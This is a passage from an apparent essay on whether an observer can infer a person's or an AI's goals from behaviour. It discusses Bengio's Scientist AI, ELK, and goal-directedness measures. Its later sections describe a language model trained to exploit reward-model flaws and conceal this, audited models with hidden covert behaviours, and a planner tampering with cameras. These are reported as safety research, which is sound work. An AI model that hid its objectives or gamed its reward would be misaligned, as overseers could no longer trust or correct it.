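A world model has to predict more people than Ana. Suppose a planner takes 10,000 bits to describe and a person's goals take 200. Describing 1,000 people separately takes 10.2 million bits. If they all share one planner, it takes

$$10{,}000 + 1{,}000 \times 200 = 210{,}000 \text{ bits}.$$

Sharing also makes rare biases affordable. The model pays the 150 bits once, and the 59,300 choices come to about 60 per person.

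Baker and colleagues similarly asked which kind of goal best explained all the paths in an experiment taken together. Goals that could change explained the paths best in the first experiment, and goals with an errand on the way did in the third. In each case, that kind of goal also best matched people's judgements. They treated the aliens as sharing a type of goal rather than a planner with biases, but in both approaches evidence from one agent helps to interpret another.

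This can settle questions that watching Ana alone never could. She eats cake only when it is in sight, so either she wants it and overlooks the cupboard, or she is avoiding it and gives in to temptation. Suppose Ben has the same planner and never eats cake, even when it is on the table. If the planner gave in to visible cake, he would have eaten it whatever he wanted. So the planner must be the one that overlooks the cupboard, and Ana wants cake. If Ben had instead eaten cake even from the cupboard, the planner could not be one that overlooks it, so Ana must be avoiding cake.

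But the argument needs the list of possible planners to be short. Without such a list, take any planner $p$ that works for everyone, and any reversible way $T$ of rewriting reward functions. Define a new planner by

$$p'(R) = p\left(T^{-1}(R)\right).$$

If person $i$ has the reward function $R_i$, then $p'(T(R_i)) = p(R_i)$, so the new planner with the rewritten rewards reproduces what every person does. This adds the length of $T$ to the description only once for the whole population. If $T$ negates every reward, this is the reversal from Armstrong and Mindermann's Proposition 8, which is mostly a change of notation.

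Other rewritings matter more. Suppose everybody stays ten minutes too long. Either the shared planner underestimates how long walks take, or every reward function includes a liking for staying put. If the two versions predict the same choices, we again can't tell bias from taste, this time for the whole town. Differences in how late people are don't necessarily help, since the model can explain them by giving each person a different degree of either optimism or fondness for staying put.

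So sharing a planner across people removes some of the ambiguity and moves the rest into the planner. This helps because a designer who can resolve the remaining ambiguity once, say with trustworthy labels for a few people, has resolved it for everyone with that planner. But a wrong answer is also wrong for everyone in the same direction, so the errors won't average out. People also don't all plan alike, which limits how far evidence about Ben applies to Ana.

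### Measuring how goal-directed something is

The bits that a goal saves can also serve as a measure of how goal-directed a system is. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, take all the noisily rational policies for a given goal, from hopeless to perfect, and find the one that best predicts the system. The score is how much better it predicts than a random guess. For a single decision with $n$ options, that is

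$$\max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\beta(\text{action}) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\right].$$

The paper's example is a mouse with cheese to its left or right, which goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. Recording each move takes 0.722 bits on average, compared with 1 bit for a coin toss, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.278 bits. (The paper uses natural logarithms, which give 0.19.) A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 1 bit.

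A mouse that runs *away* from the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.278. MacDermott and colleagues note this and mention that policies that do worse than chance could be given a negative score. Without that change, a high score shows that the outcome isn't an accident, but not whether the mouse is seeking the cheese or avoiding it.

The score also depends on which outcomes one considers. Every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does, so the measure is useful only if the goals concern something other than the actions themselves. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would reveal little.

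One of their experiments shows that an inferred goal can be too narrow. In a small grid world, they widened the target from one square to as many as four and computed the best policy each time. The score for the true goal fell because a larger target is easier to hit. When their algorithm had to infer the goal, the score stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest target squares and so appeared to want only those.

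Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no such measure can be objective. One reason they give is that goals have no natural level of detail. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and one can always add another condition. Another reason is that the measure treats the mouse as the only agent. If two mice compete for the cheese and one walks away from it, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best move then depends on how the other decides, and the calculation soon becomes intractable. They conclude that a score describes how well a modelling framework fits a system, not a property the system has by itself.

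They are right that the observer contributes something, and their opponents largely agree. Orseau and colleagues call their own probability subjective, and MacDermott and colleagues describe their score as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides. But that doesn't make every attribution equally good. Once an observer fixes the variables, the mouse's 0.278 bits is as definite as any measurement, and replacing the cheddar with brie would answer some questions about detail. Their argument is strongest when two descriptions save the same number of bits. One observer could then build biases into the model and another could build in tastes, and no prediction would show either to be wrong.

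### Carrying a description into new conditions

A goal variable was appealing because it would still work after the roadworks. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* examines how far that holds, even for a perfectly rational agent. In the paper's setup, an observer sees the agent's decisions and their results, including how well each result serves the agent's goal. The agent always does what it believes is best, and its beliefs about the effects of its actions are correct in the conditions where the observer has watched it. The observer still doesn't know what the agent believes about conditions it hasn't met.

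The paper's example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. Suppose patients start taking another drug that fixes their blood pressure at a level that 40% of them already had. Among those 40%, the first treatment works for everyone and the second for half, so the first is ahead by 0.2 averaged over all patients. The other 60% have never had that blood pressure, and the AI may believe anything about how they would respond. In its own estimation, the first treatment's advantage could therefore lie anywhere in

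$$0.2 \pm 0.6, \quad \text{that is, from } -0.4 \text{ to } 0.8.$$

The observer can't rule out either choice. Watching the AI in more kinds of surroundings narrows the range of possibilities. But if the AI knows only that something about blood pressure has changed, not what, its past behaviour doesn't rule anything out.

All this assumes that the observer can see how well things are going by the agent's own standard, but with people that is in doubt. If the AI has its own idea of health, and counts a patient as healthy in at least 90% of the cases where the measured outcome is good, the guaranteed range widens to between −0.64 and 0.82. If the AI's idea of health has no connection to the measured outcome, the observer learns nothing, and the range is −1 to 1.

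Descriptions that fit past behaviour equally well can also make different predictions in new conditions. A phone that shows true walking times should make Ana start arriving on time if she has been misjudging walks, but it should change nothing if she likes to linger. A world model that adopted one description more or less by chance may therefore mispredict her behaviour as well as misjudge her welfare. The wrong prediction is the lesser problem, because the model can learn from it. But if Ana carries on as before, someone who thinks she misjudges walks can still add that she doesn't trust the phone.

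### Predicting people without a slot for goals

A model can also predict people well without an explicit variable for a goal. The best-known example is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues made by training a language model, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, to predict what people did in psychology experiments. They described it in *Centaur* (2024), which *Nature* published in 2025 as *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. The training data, called Psych-101, covers 160 experiments in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices, all transcribed into ordinary language.

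Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. They measured prediction error as the negative logarithm of the probability a model assigned to what the person did. Centaur's error averaged 0.44 per response, compared with 0.58 for Llama before this training and 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for each task. Centaur beat these specialised models in all but one of the experiments where the researchers could compare the two.

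Centaur also had a lower error than the specialised model when tasks changed. Psych-101 includes a task about spaceships that search planets for treasure. On a version with magic carpets, which was not in the training data, Centaur's error was 0.51 and the specialised model's was 0.61. When a task with two options gained a third, the errors were 0.42 and 0.98. So a model can generalise to new conditions, within limits, without a separate component for the goal.

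Centaur looks much too long by the standards of the two-part code. Its advantage over the specialised models is about 0.19 bits per response, or some 2 million bits if it held for every choice in Psych-101. Training added roughly 100 million parameters, 0.15% of the number in Llama, and these take 1.7 billion bits at 16 bits each. Their description length is lower than that, since many of those bits are surely redundant, but nobody chose Centaur for its short description. Whether a world model contains agent variables may depend on how heavily its designers penalise length and computation. A strong penalty favours a short summary such as "she wants X and plans roughly well". If only accuracy counts, a large network may predict better without any such summary, or with one that nobody has located.

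*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) accepts that Centaur predicts very well, but questions whether this is evidence that it works as human minds do. Participants in Psych-101, unlike Ana in the mornings, are often given instructions that tell them what to aim for, such as finding treasure, so it is also easy to predict their behaviour without inferring goals.

Binz and colleagues used Centaur to find an explanation that people can read. In one experiment, participants chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. Another language model suggested that people count the positive ratings and let the best expert break ties. This rule predicted less well than Centaur, so the researchers looked at the choices that only Centaur predicted correctly and found that people had sided with a better expert against the majority. A weighted mixture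 of counting ratings and trusting the best expert then predicted as well as Centaur. One number in the mixture measures how strongly people favour the best expert, but we can't tell from the choices whether favouring her that much is a mistake.

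## Whether naming a goal in plain language fixes its meaning

Finding out which goals Centaur attributes to people requires searching its billions of parameters. Scientist AI is meant to avoid that search by giving every variable in its world model a name in ordinary language. An operator could then ask for the probability of "Ana wants cake". The answer is useful only if the variable with that name stands for what the operator means by "wants".

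### Sentences as names

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio and colleagues start from a vast set of variables that are each either true or false. Every variable has a sentence as its name, and the sentence must state a definite property of the world. "Hello!" doesn't do this, but "Yoshua uttered Hello!" does. A causal model is a program that specifies, for each variable, which other variables cause it and how. The prior favours short programs, and the Predictor $Q$ learns to approximate the posterior, which is the prior updated on a fixed dataset $D$:

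$$Q(y \mid x) \approx P(y \mid x, D).$$

Before training, a step called contextualization sorts the data into facts and records of what people said. Measurements, proofs and the results of computations count as facts. For nearly everything else, the system stores only that a certain source made a certain claim on a certain date. One of the paper's examples is a Flat Earth Society web page which said in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The dataset records as fact only that the page said this. Whether the Earth is accelerating upward is a separate variable, whose probability depends on how well it fits with everything else.

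The paper rewrites the sentence "Red is the best color" in two ways. One passage has "Yoshua prefers the color red over others", and another records that Yoshua Bengio said it. The first version attributes a preference to him, but people also praise a color to be polite, for example when a friend has just painted the kitchen red. Under the paper's own rules, only the second version could come straight from an ordinary conversation, and the system would have to infer the preference.

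Bengio and colleagues class the intentions, thoughts and beliefs of agents as unobservable, and think we can generally only infer their probability. They don't list goals, but these surely belong there too. A second component, the Explainer, gives the Predictor practice with such variables by proposing statements that might account for a record. If the record is that someone claimed X, the Explainer has to include X itself among those statements. So if Ben writes "Ana wants cake", the Predictor must estimate how likely it is that Ana wants cake, and perhaps also that Ben wants some and hopes Ana will order it.

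### What the paper proves about unobservable things

The paper uses "theorem" and "proposition" only for results that follow strictly from its definitions and requirements, and "claim", "argument" and "assumption" for points that rest on considerations the researchers can't yet formalise. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the work, also says that the safety case rests on assumptions and gives no absolute guarantee.

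What the paper offers for unobservable statements is a claim. Nobody may ever be able to check whether Ana wants cake. But "the posterior probability that Ana wants cake is between 0.6 and 0.7" is a mathematical statement, and the prior and the data determine whether it is true. If the Predictor's error is at most $\delta$, then

$$\ell + \delta < Q < h - \delta \quad \Rightarrow \quad \ell < P < h.$$

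If the error is at most 0.02, for example, an output of 0.65 means that the posterior probability is between 0.63 and 0.67. Bengio and colleagues assume that the Predictor gets this close to the posterior on the questions people ask. From that assumption, they prove that with enough training, cases where the Predictor is confident and the posterior is not become vanishingly rare.

These results concern how well the Predictor matches the posterior, but the posterior could itself be wrong about Ana. The paper requires the data to reveal, in the long run, everything about the causal model that observable variables could reveal. If two causal models agree about everything observable, even such data can't distinguish them, so their posterior odds remain equal to their prior odds, as they did for two decompositions of the same policy.

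### The cost of a hidden meaning

The mathematics allows the variable called "Ana wants cake" to track something else, but Bengio and colleagues expect the data to prevent this. The same words name the variable and appear in what people say, and the variable has to fit paraphrases, translations, contradictions and measurements from many sources. The shortest description of all this data uses one shared meaning. A variable with a hidden, different meaning would need extra bits, which a two-part code justifies only if better predictions save at least as many.

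This argument relies on two assumptions. The first is that, with enough data, the most probable causal models will use facts about the world to explain much of what people say. For example, if many chemists report that a compound has some property, the simplest explanation is usually that the compound does have it. The second is that the Predictor will achieve "semantic coverage". This means that it doesn't confidently exclude the intended reading of a sentence unless the data deductively warrant doing so, and that any remaining ambiguity shows up as uncertainty.

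Bengio and colleagues support the second assumption by pointing to how well existing language models handle language, but they add that this skill doesn't guarantee that a variable means what its name suggests. They recommend testing whether the answers stay consistent across paraphrases, translations and contradictions. When asked in his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (2025) which part of the plan might be hardest, Bengio mentioned that the variables' meanings might drift. He had arguments against this but couldn't completely rule it out, and he suggested checking the meanings against what a normal language model would say.

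The paper doesn't apply its argument to words for goals. An obvious first case is a reversed meaning, in which "Ana wants cake" is true exactly when she wants to avoid cake. Behaviour and simplicity couldn't rule out this reading, because the reversed decomposition is only a few bits longer than the original.

When the data include human text, reversing the meaning of "wants" makes the world model more complex. A good world model will contain a general rule that people mostly say what they believe. Under the reversed meaning, that rule fails whenever someone says "wants", so the model needs an exception. It needs more exceptions for sentences such as "she wanted the job and was delighted to get it". Even if a single 30-bit instruction could reverse everything to do with wanting, the reversed meaning would start out a billion times less probable, and more data would not close the gap because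 the reversed meaning predicts nothing better. So plain language probably settles whether Ana's goal is cake or its opposite, provided that the rest of her psychology is fixed.

### "She likes it" and "she can't resist it"

The rest of Ana's psychology isn't fixed, though. She may want cake but forget what is in the cupboard, or she may want to avoid it but give in when she sees it. People describe their friends in both ways, saying "out of sight, out of mind" about some and "she can't keep her hands off it" about others. Both accounts use "wants" in the ordinary way, so the penalty for a hidden meaning doesn't apply to either.

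The word "wants" can also refer either to a craving or to what a person would choose if the craving went away. Someone on a diet can use it in the first sense in "I want it so badly" and in the second in "no, I really don't want any" within a minute, without confusing anyone. If Ana craves cake but wouldn't choose it without the craving, we could know everything about her psychology and still not know whether to call "Ana wants cake" true. Semantic coverage assumes an intended reading, which is reasonable for a sentence about rain in Montreal, but an operator who asks what Ana wants may never have decided which reading they intend.

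The operator could ask a more specific question, such as whether Ana craves cake, or whether she would say tomorrow that she was glad to have eaten it. The second question is close to a checkable prediction, and the system should be good at answering it. But a designer who treats the answer as what Ana really wants has made a normative assumption. Writing that assumption in English is still better than hiding it in a planner, because Ana could read it and object.

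### Human text as evidence about goals

Perhaps the designers needn't choose a definition, because text contains the assumptions that behaviour alone doesn't supply. Novels, diaries, advice columns and court judgments are full of people explaining what other people wanted and where they went wrong. When someone hits his thumb with a hammer, almost everyone who writes about it will treat it as an accident. A model that learned from such text would have something like the theory of mind that lets us make these judgements easily.

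Suppose the data include written explanations from 1,000 people who, like Ana, eat cake when they see it and leave it alone when it is in the cupboard. Of these people, 700 say that they gave in to temptation and 300 say that they forgot about the rest of the cake. If the model treats these explanations as accurate and has no other information about Ana, it should assign a 70% probability to her wanting to avoid cake.

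The model can't just assume they are right, because the dataset shows only that they said it. It could learn how reliable a source of weather reports is by comparing the reports with instrument readings. But it can check what people say they want only against their behaviour, which fits both accounts, and against other things people say. It could assume that people who report their lunch accurately also report their motives accurately, but many don't. If a third of the 700 actually wanted the cake and spoke of temptation because it sounded better, the split would become 467 to 533 and the likelier account of Ana would change, even though the records would be the same.

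This also weakens the case for expecting facts to dominate the explanation. Rain explains wet streets and umbrellas, and also what the forecaster says. Ana's wanting cake likewise explains both what she eats and what Ben says about her, but the rival account explains them too.

Text also contains more than one set of assumptions. As Armstrong and Mindermann's examples showed, judgements of the same behaviour differ between cultures, and one person's judgement can change after an argument. A good world model should predict these differences, including who will call Ana weak-willed and who will say she just likes cake. But it would then have learned several standards for judging her, and predicting accurately who holds each standard would not determine which one to apply.

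It is unclear what a probability would mean in such a case. If the system returns 0.6 for "Ana wants cake", that might be its confidence in a fact about her, or in a reading of "wants" under which the sentence is true. It might also be a learned estimate of the share of people who would say so, which needn't be a good estimate of anything about Ana. Bengio and colleagues limit their accuracy argument to claims with a determinate truth value. They count "Agent A said 'torture is wrong'" as such a claim, whatever the status of moral claims themselves. If calling Ana's evening a mistake is a moral claim, the argument may not cover it.

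### What is so and what people would say

Researchers have mostly studied this difference as the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a model that predicts what cameras will show, and a planner that searches for actions leading to futures that look good. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people whatever is really happening. The model may contain information about the tampering, and the problem is how to get the model to report it.

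One could train a second component, a "reporter", to answer questions using the model's internal state, with people supplying the correct answers in situations they understand. A "direct translator", which reports what the model has inferred, would answer every training question correctly. So would a "human simulator", which predicts what a person watching the cameras would conclude. Their answers would differ only when the cameras fool people, and in those cases nobody can supply the correct answers for training.

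Fixing this is hard. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the model's internal state, in the hope of favouring the translator. But a human simulator could also earn this reward by using that state as a source of random numbers. It would pick one of the situations a person would consider possible and describe it as though it were real. Its answers would vary a lot without becoming more informative.

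Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. In their example, an AI answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. The developers can check its answers about those, but they can't check its answer about whether the sun was shining, because they have no measurements of sunshine. Friedl and colleagues think their results also apply to non-agentic systems such as Scientist AI.

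An operator can ask Scientist AI how likely someone is to say X, or how likely X is to be true. The Explainer has to put the considerations behind an answer into words, the Predictor gives each a probability, and training penalises inconsistencies among them. Bengio and colleagues call this a partial solution, since the network may contain beliefs that are never put into words. Bengio says the system's answers might omit information it has, but with enough data and computation, people can confidently trust the answers it gives.

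The paper doesn't discuss the impossibility theorem, but its requirements suggest a reply. The theorem concerns training that is indifferent between equally capable agents. Bengio and colleagues require a training objective that only the exact posterior minimises, so a Predictor that gave different answers about sunshine would score worse. If such an objective can be built, training on it would avoid this indifference. But feedback can't be used to check the answers about sunshine, so the prior and the consistency requirement would have to determine them. For Ana's goal, both accounts are consistent, so the choice between them would depend on the prior.

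Friedl and colleagues assume that each question names exactly one variable, which has a value whether or not anyone can see it. This suits questions about sunshine and about the mechanism behind Ana's choices. But if her goal is what people would judge it to be once they knew her circumstances and had thought about it, their judgment is the correct answer. A human simulator would then be right by definition if it simulated well-informed and thoughtful people, at least where those people agree, though it would still be wrong if it simulated badly informed people.

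### Goals about things that may not exist

Ana's goals also depend on her own picture of the world. The AI researcher John Wentworth calls this the pointers problem. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), he imagines an AI that learns his values by showing him pictures of possible worlds and asking him to rank them. He ranks a world low if he sees mass graves on the news, so the AI concludes that he wants killings kept out of the news. But he cares about the killings themselves, most of which he would never hear about. Even a perfectly rational person's choices reveal nothing about how much she values the happiness of strangers she can't affect.

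So the AI should serve what Wentworth cares about, not his impression of it. But some things people care about don't exist. Suppose Ana leaves out a slice of cake for her grandmother's ghost. She wants the ghost to be pleased, not just to believe that it is. If the AI adopts her picture of the world, it will make bad predictions, but its own picture doesn't contain the ghost she cares about.

Naming variables in plain language helps Scientist AI describe Ana's goal in her own terms without treating her beliefs as true. It could give a high probability to "Ana wants her grandmother's ghost to be pleased" and a tiny one to "the ghost exists". But this doesn't settle what would satisfy the goal, or whether a helper should clear away the plate. A wish to eat healthily raises a milder version of the problem, since Ana may be wrong about which foods are healthy.

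### When the goal stays open

Suppose the two accounts of Ana fit the data equally well. Bengio and colleagues (2025) say that if only one of two equally good explanations predicts harm, the system should average over both and report the resulting probability of harm, because choosing one would be arbitrary and overconfident. If the two accounts of Ana also have the same prior probability, the Predictor should return 0.5 for "Ana wants cake".

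But the two accounts will rarely have the same prior probability. If "she can't resist it" takes 10 fewer bits to write than "she likes it and forgets the cupboard", it gets odds of 1,024 to 1. The system would then report with 99.9% confidence that Ana wants to avoid cake, although no observation favours that account. To an operator, this would look like a well-supported answer. Bengio and colleagues call the choice of language for the theories an important question but don't settle it. If the two accounts amount to two readings of "wants", such confidence would also violate semantic coverage, since the data don't deductively exclude either reading. Neither paper suggests it, but operators could compute the probability under several reasonable priors and treat the goal as unknown if the results range from 0.1 to 0.9.

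Even an honest 0.5 doesn't determine what a safety check will do. The guardrail in the 2026 paper compares the log-odds of a harmful event if the system acts with the log-odds if it holds back. It blocks the action if the increase reaches a threshold. Suppose the cake is on the table, a robot proposes to lock it away, and the probability that Ana wants cake is 0.5. Let the lowest probability used in the calculation be 0.01, to avoid infinite log-odds. The result depends on how the designers word the harmful event:

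| Harmful event | Probability if the robot locks the cake away | Probability if it does nothing | Increase in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot acts against Ana's wishes | 0.5 | 0.01 | 4.6 |
| Ana's evening goes against her wishes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

With a threshold of 2, the first wording blocks the robot and the second lets it go ahead. The second would also let the robot serve Ana cake on evenings when the cake is in the cupboard. The robot could therefore reverse every choice she makes about cake, and the check would show no increase in harm, because on average she loses as much through her own habits.

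The first wording leaves Ana alone, which most people would probably prefer from a robot that doesn't know what she wants. But it works only while the system is uncertain. When the odds are 1,024 to 1 that she wants to avoid cake, the first wording also lets the robot lock the cake away. The 2025 proposal to block whatever is harmful under any plausible interpretation of a safety rule has the same weakness, because an interpretation with a probability of 0.001 may no longer count as plausible.

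Blocking also isn't always cautious. Bengio and colleagues note that their comparison assumes holding back is the conservative option, and that cases where it carries its own risks need a separate analysis. If Ana wants to catch her bus, a guardrail that keeps blocking the 8:00 taxi means she keeps missing it.

The paper's central safety theorem is of limited help here. It bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, and the bound is small if serious harm takes many coordinated errors and training doesn't favour them. In one illustration, serious harm requires a mental-health chatbot's guardrail to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the chance of all 10,000 would be $10^{-20000}$. Bengio and colleagues stress that the numbers are only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. Independence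 would be a particularly bad assumption for goals, since one misreading of "wants" could affect every question that uses the word. If that misreading had a 1% chance and caused all 10,000 errors, the chance of all 10,000 would also be 1%.

Bengio and colleagues consider a systematic failure of meaning, and argue that a failure that served a harmful plan would be rare and that training wouldn't favour it. But their argument concerns Predictors that depart from the posterior. The theorem also uses the posterior to measure harm, so if the posterior is wrong about what "wants" means, a Predictor that matches it counts as accurate and may count as safe. The paper leaves open whether the posterior captures the relevant hazards.

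Designers could avoid some of this by having the guardrail predict whether Ana would object if the robot told her its plan. Because the prediction is about what she would say, the system can learn it from data and people can check it. The guardrail would protect her from a robot that overrides her wishes for her supposed good, but not from one persuasive enough to talk her into agreeing.

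## Whether looking inside the agent settles its goals

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is about policies, and a policy doesn't include the process that produces it. Two programs can make the same choices for different reasons, and someone who reads their code may be able to tell them apart. So perhaps we would know what Ana wants if we could see how she makes her choices.

### What a variable's name is worth

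Armstrong and Mindermann make this point with Alice's poker hand. One program judges her chance of winning from the cards and calls in order to win money. The other judges it from Bob's manner and calls in order to lose to him. Alice has a full house, kings over tens, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. With 45 cards unseen, the chance of that is 1 in 990, but he is betting as if he has them.

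More observation would distinguish these two programs, since only the second would fold if Bob looked nervous. Armstrong and Mindermann add that if Alice were human, people could look at what she does in other circumstances, such as when she knows Bob's cards, but that they would already be relying on a huge number of normative assumptions. Reading the code is supposed to show the goal directly.

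It does so only if the number in the second program really is Alice's chance of winning. Suppose we keep the program exactly as it is and rename that number:

| Name of the number | Its value when Bob looks confident | Why Alice calls | What she wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Alice wins | Low | She expects to lose | To lose to Bob |
| Chance that Bob wins | Low | She thinks he is bluffing | To win money |

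The program still makes the same move in every possible hand, by the same steps, but the new name reverses the goal we read in it. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the method works only if the names of variables and functions mean what they seem to mean, and a human brain has no such names.

We could compare the number with the results of the hands. If it is usually high in hands that Alice wins, it looks like her estimate of her chance of winning. But she may be a poor judge of people, and then her estimate would often be high in hands she loses. To know what the number stands for, we would have to know whether she is making a mistake, which we had hoped to learn from the code.

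### Code without labels

Armstrong later distinguished two kinds of knowledge about an agent that go beyond knowing its policy, which is black-box knowledge. White-box knowledge adds the algorithm, like source code with every name replaced by a random string. Structured white-box knowledge also labels which parts of the algorithm are beliefs, which are preferences and which select the actions. Several algorithms can produce the same policy, and several sets of labels can fit the same algorithm.

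He thinks simplicity works very well for inferring an algorithm from a policy, but not for labelling the algorithm's parts. One could swap the labels "beliefs" and "preferences" and keep the same diagram, or call nearly the whole agent the action selector and reduce the other two parts to wires that pass information along. This last labelling is the indifferent planner again, and it is simpler than a sensible one because nobody has to specify where one part ends and the next begins.

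Armstrong proposes saying more about what the labels mean, for instance that observations should change beliefs quickly and preferences slowly. That would help classify Ana's belief about what is in the cupboard, which changes as soon as she opens the door. It would help less with her idea of how long the walk to the bus takes, which she may have held for years, or with a craving for cake, which may be gone in ten minutes.

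One reader thought the labels might be easier to find than this suggests. When hockey teams change ends after the first period, every player starts skating towards the other net. A description that records the team's goal separately would need only one correction, while one that doesn't would have to be rewritten. Armstrong replied that a division that comes easily to people might or might not be simple for a system without their theory of mind, which he regards as an empirical question. Another reader asked what would happen if no part of the agent corresponded to its preferences, and onlookers instead calculated them from many parts at once. In that case, a perfect copy of the source code wouldn't contain Ana's goal, only the information needed to calculate it once somebody had chosen the formula.

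### Changing what the actions do

An outsider can also probe an agent without reading its code, by changing the consequences of what it does. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) counts a system as an agent if it would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe stops the water very well, but it isn't an agent, because it wouldn't adjust if the pipe were wider.

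Their main example is a mouse on ice, in the middle of three squares. It reaches the square it heads for 75% of the time and otherwise slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Heading right therefore gets the cheese with a probability of

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70,$$

and heading left gets it with a probability of 0.30. If the experimenter now puts the cheese on the left 90% of the time, these figures swap, and a mouse that has learned about the change will head left. It will also head left if the cheese stays put but the ice starts carrying it the wrong way 75% of the time.

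A further step separates what the mouse wants from what it uses only as a means. The experimenter makes the cheese appear regardless of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, its position mattered only as a way to get cheese.

This test rules out the explanation that the mouse just wants to head right, because a mouse with that goal would ignore the cheese being moved. It can also distinguish between the two explanations for Ana's lateness. Suppose her boss moves the meeting to noon. If she has been missing the bus to avoid the meeting, she no longer has a reason to miss it and should start leaving at 8:00. If she has misjudged the walk, she should keep leaving at 8:10.

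The cake case is harder. Suppose someone tells Ana that the cake in the cupboard was made with a new recipe that won't interfere with her diet. If she has been avoiding cake because of the diet, she can now fetch it. If she has always wanted cake and only overlooked the cupboard, she will fetch it too, because the news has reminded her that the cake is there. The test works only when the agent knows about the change, but telling Ana about it also changes what she is thinking about.

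The test doesn't determine a goal's direction either. A mouse that fled from cheese would respond to the same changes as one that sought it, so the procedure would draw the same diagram, with cheese marked as the thing that matters. Kenton and colleagues assume that agents do the best they can for their goals after every change, in which case the mouse's behaviour would reveal the direction. But this is an assumption about the planner, and it may not hold for Ana. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem also covers these experiments, because its observer already knows how she would respond to every such change.

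The procedure's result also depends on which variables the experimenter includes. If the diagram leaves out the cheese, the mouse's position becomes its goal. Kenton and colleagues also describe a common design for learning systems in which one component forecasts rewards and another acts on those forecasts. A detailed diagram of this design shows two agents, one whose goal is to forecast accurately and one whose goal is to follow the forecasts. A coarser diagram, which they also call accurate, shows a single agent whose goal is reward.

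The result also depends on where the agent's boundary is drawn. A thermostat alone fails the test because it wouldn't adapt if the heater began to cool the room, but the thermostat together with its designers passes because they would have built it differently if they had known the heater would do that. MacDermott and colleagues object that the procedure assumes that some variables represent utilities, and that it gives a yes-or-no answer although goal-directedness seems to come in degrees.

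### How long a choice takes

We can't read a person's mind as we can read source code, but the time she takes to choose can help reveal her preferences when her choices are noisy, as the economists Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer showed in *Time Will Tell* (2021).

Choice frequencies alone can mislead. Say that Ana picks fruit over cake on 60% of evenings. On those evenings she is only slightly more drawn to the fruit, by 1 unit, but on the other 40% she is strongly drawn to the cake, by 4 units. On average the cake is ahead by

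$$0.4 \times 4 - 0.6 \times 1 = 1 \text{ unit},$$

although she picks it less often. Economists usually exclude such cases by assuming that the noise has a symmetric shape.

Response times make that assumption unnecessary in some cases. The key premise is that people decide faster when one option seems much better than the other. Let $v$ be how far ahead the fruit seems on a given evening. Ana has then decided by time $t$ only if the gap, in either direction, is at least some size $d$, and a longer time corresponds to a smaller gap. Suppose that by every time $t$, she has picked fruit on at least as many evenings as cake. It follows that gaps of every size favour fruit at least as often as cake, and so does the average:

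$$\mathbb{E}[v] = \int_0^\infty \left[\Pr(v > d) - \Pr(v < -d)\right] \mathrm{d}d \;\geq\; 0.$$

In the example with 1 and 4 units, the condition fails, because Ana's choices of cake are few but quick. An economist who timed her choices would see that the 60% can't be taken at face value.

This is a real gain from evidence that most models of choice ignore. However, the method assumes that the momentary pulls average out to what the options are worth to Ana. A craving that pulls her towards cake every evening doesn't average out, so the method would count it as part of the cake's value. The method also assumes that she picks whatever seems better at the moment. Someone who quickly picked the worse option whenever the gap was large would produce the same data with the opposite preference. If we count the time she takes to choose as part of her behaviour, Theorem 1 applies to it too.

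### AI systems with a planted goal

Researchers can train an objective into an AI system and see whether others find it, which gives them a known answer to check against that they don't have with people. Marks and colleagues did this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). One team trained a language model to exploit known flaws in its reward model, the program that scores its answers during training, and not to reveal that it was doing so. Other teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective.

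*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the model's goal. The teams tried behavioural tests, searches of the training data and tools for inspecting the model's internal activity. But *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that success relied heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without the data failed. Training data is evidence about how the model acquired a goal, rather than about what the model does or how it works. For Ana, the equivalent would be a record of her upbringing.

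Sheshadri and colleagues later built a larger test, with 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some defer to users who are plainly wrong, and others subtly favour Russia's interests when discussing policy. An AI auditor questioned each model with various tools and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. With ordinary conversation alone, the auditor succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which had the model continue many different pieces of raw text outside the usual chat format, raised this to 58.0%.

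That tool doesn't look inside the model. The tools that read or altered internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, but lowered it by nearly four points on the models with the strongest training against confessing. With one such tool, which pushes a model's activity in the direction associated with honesty, the auditor succeeded only 22.3% of the time. The models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the auditor followed the false leads.

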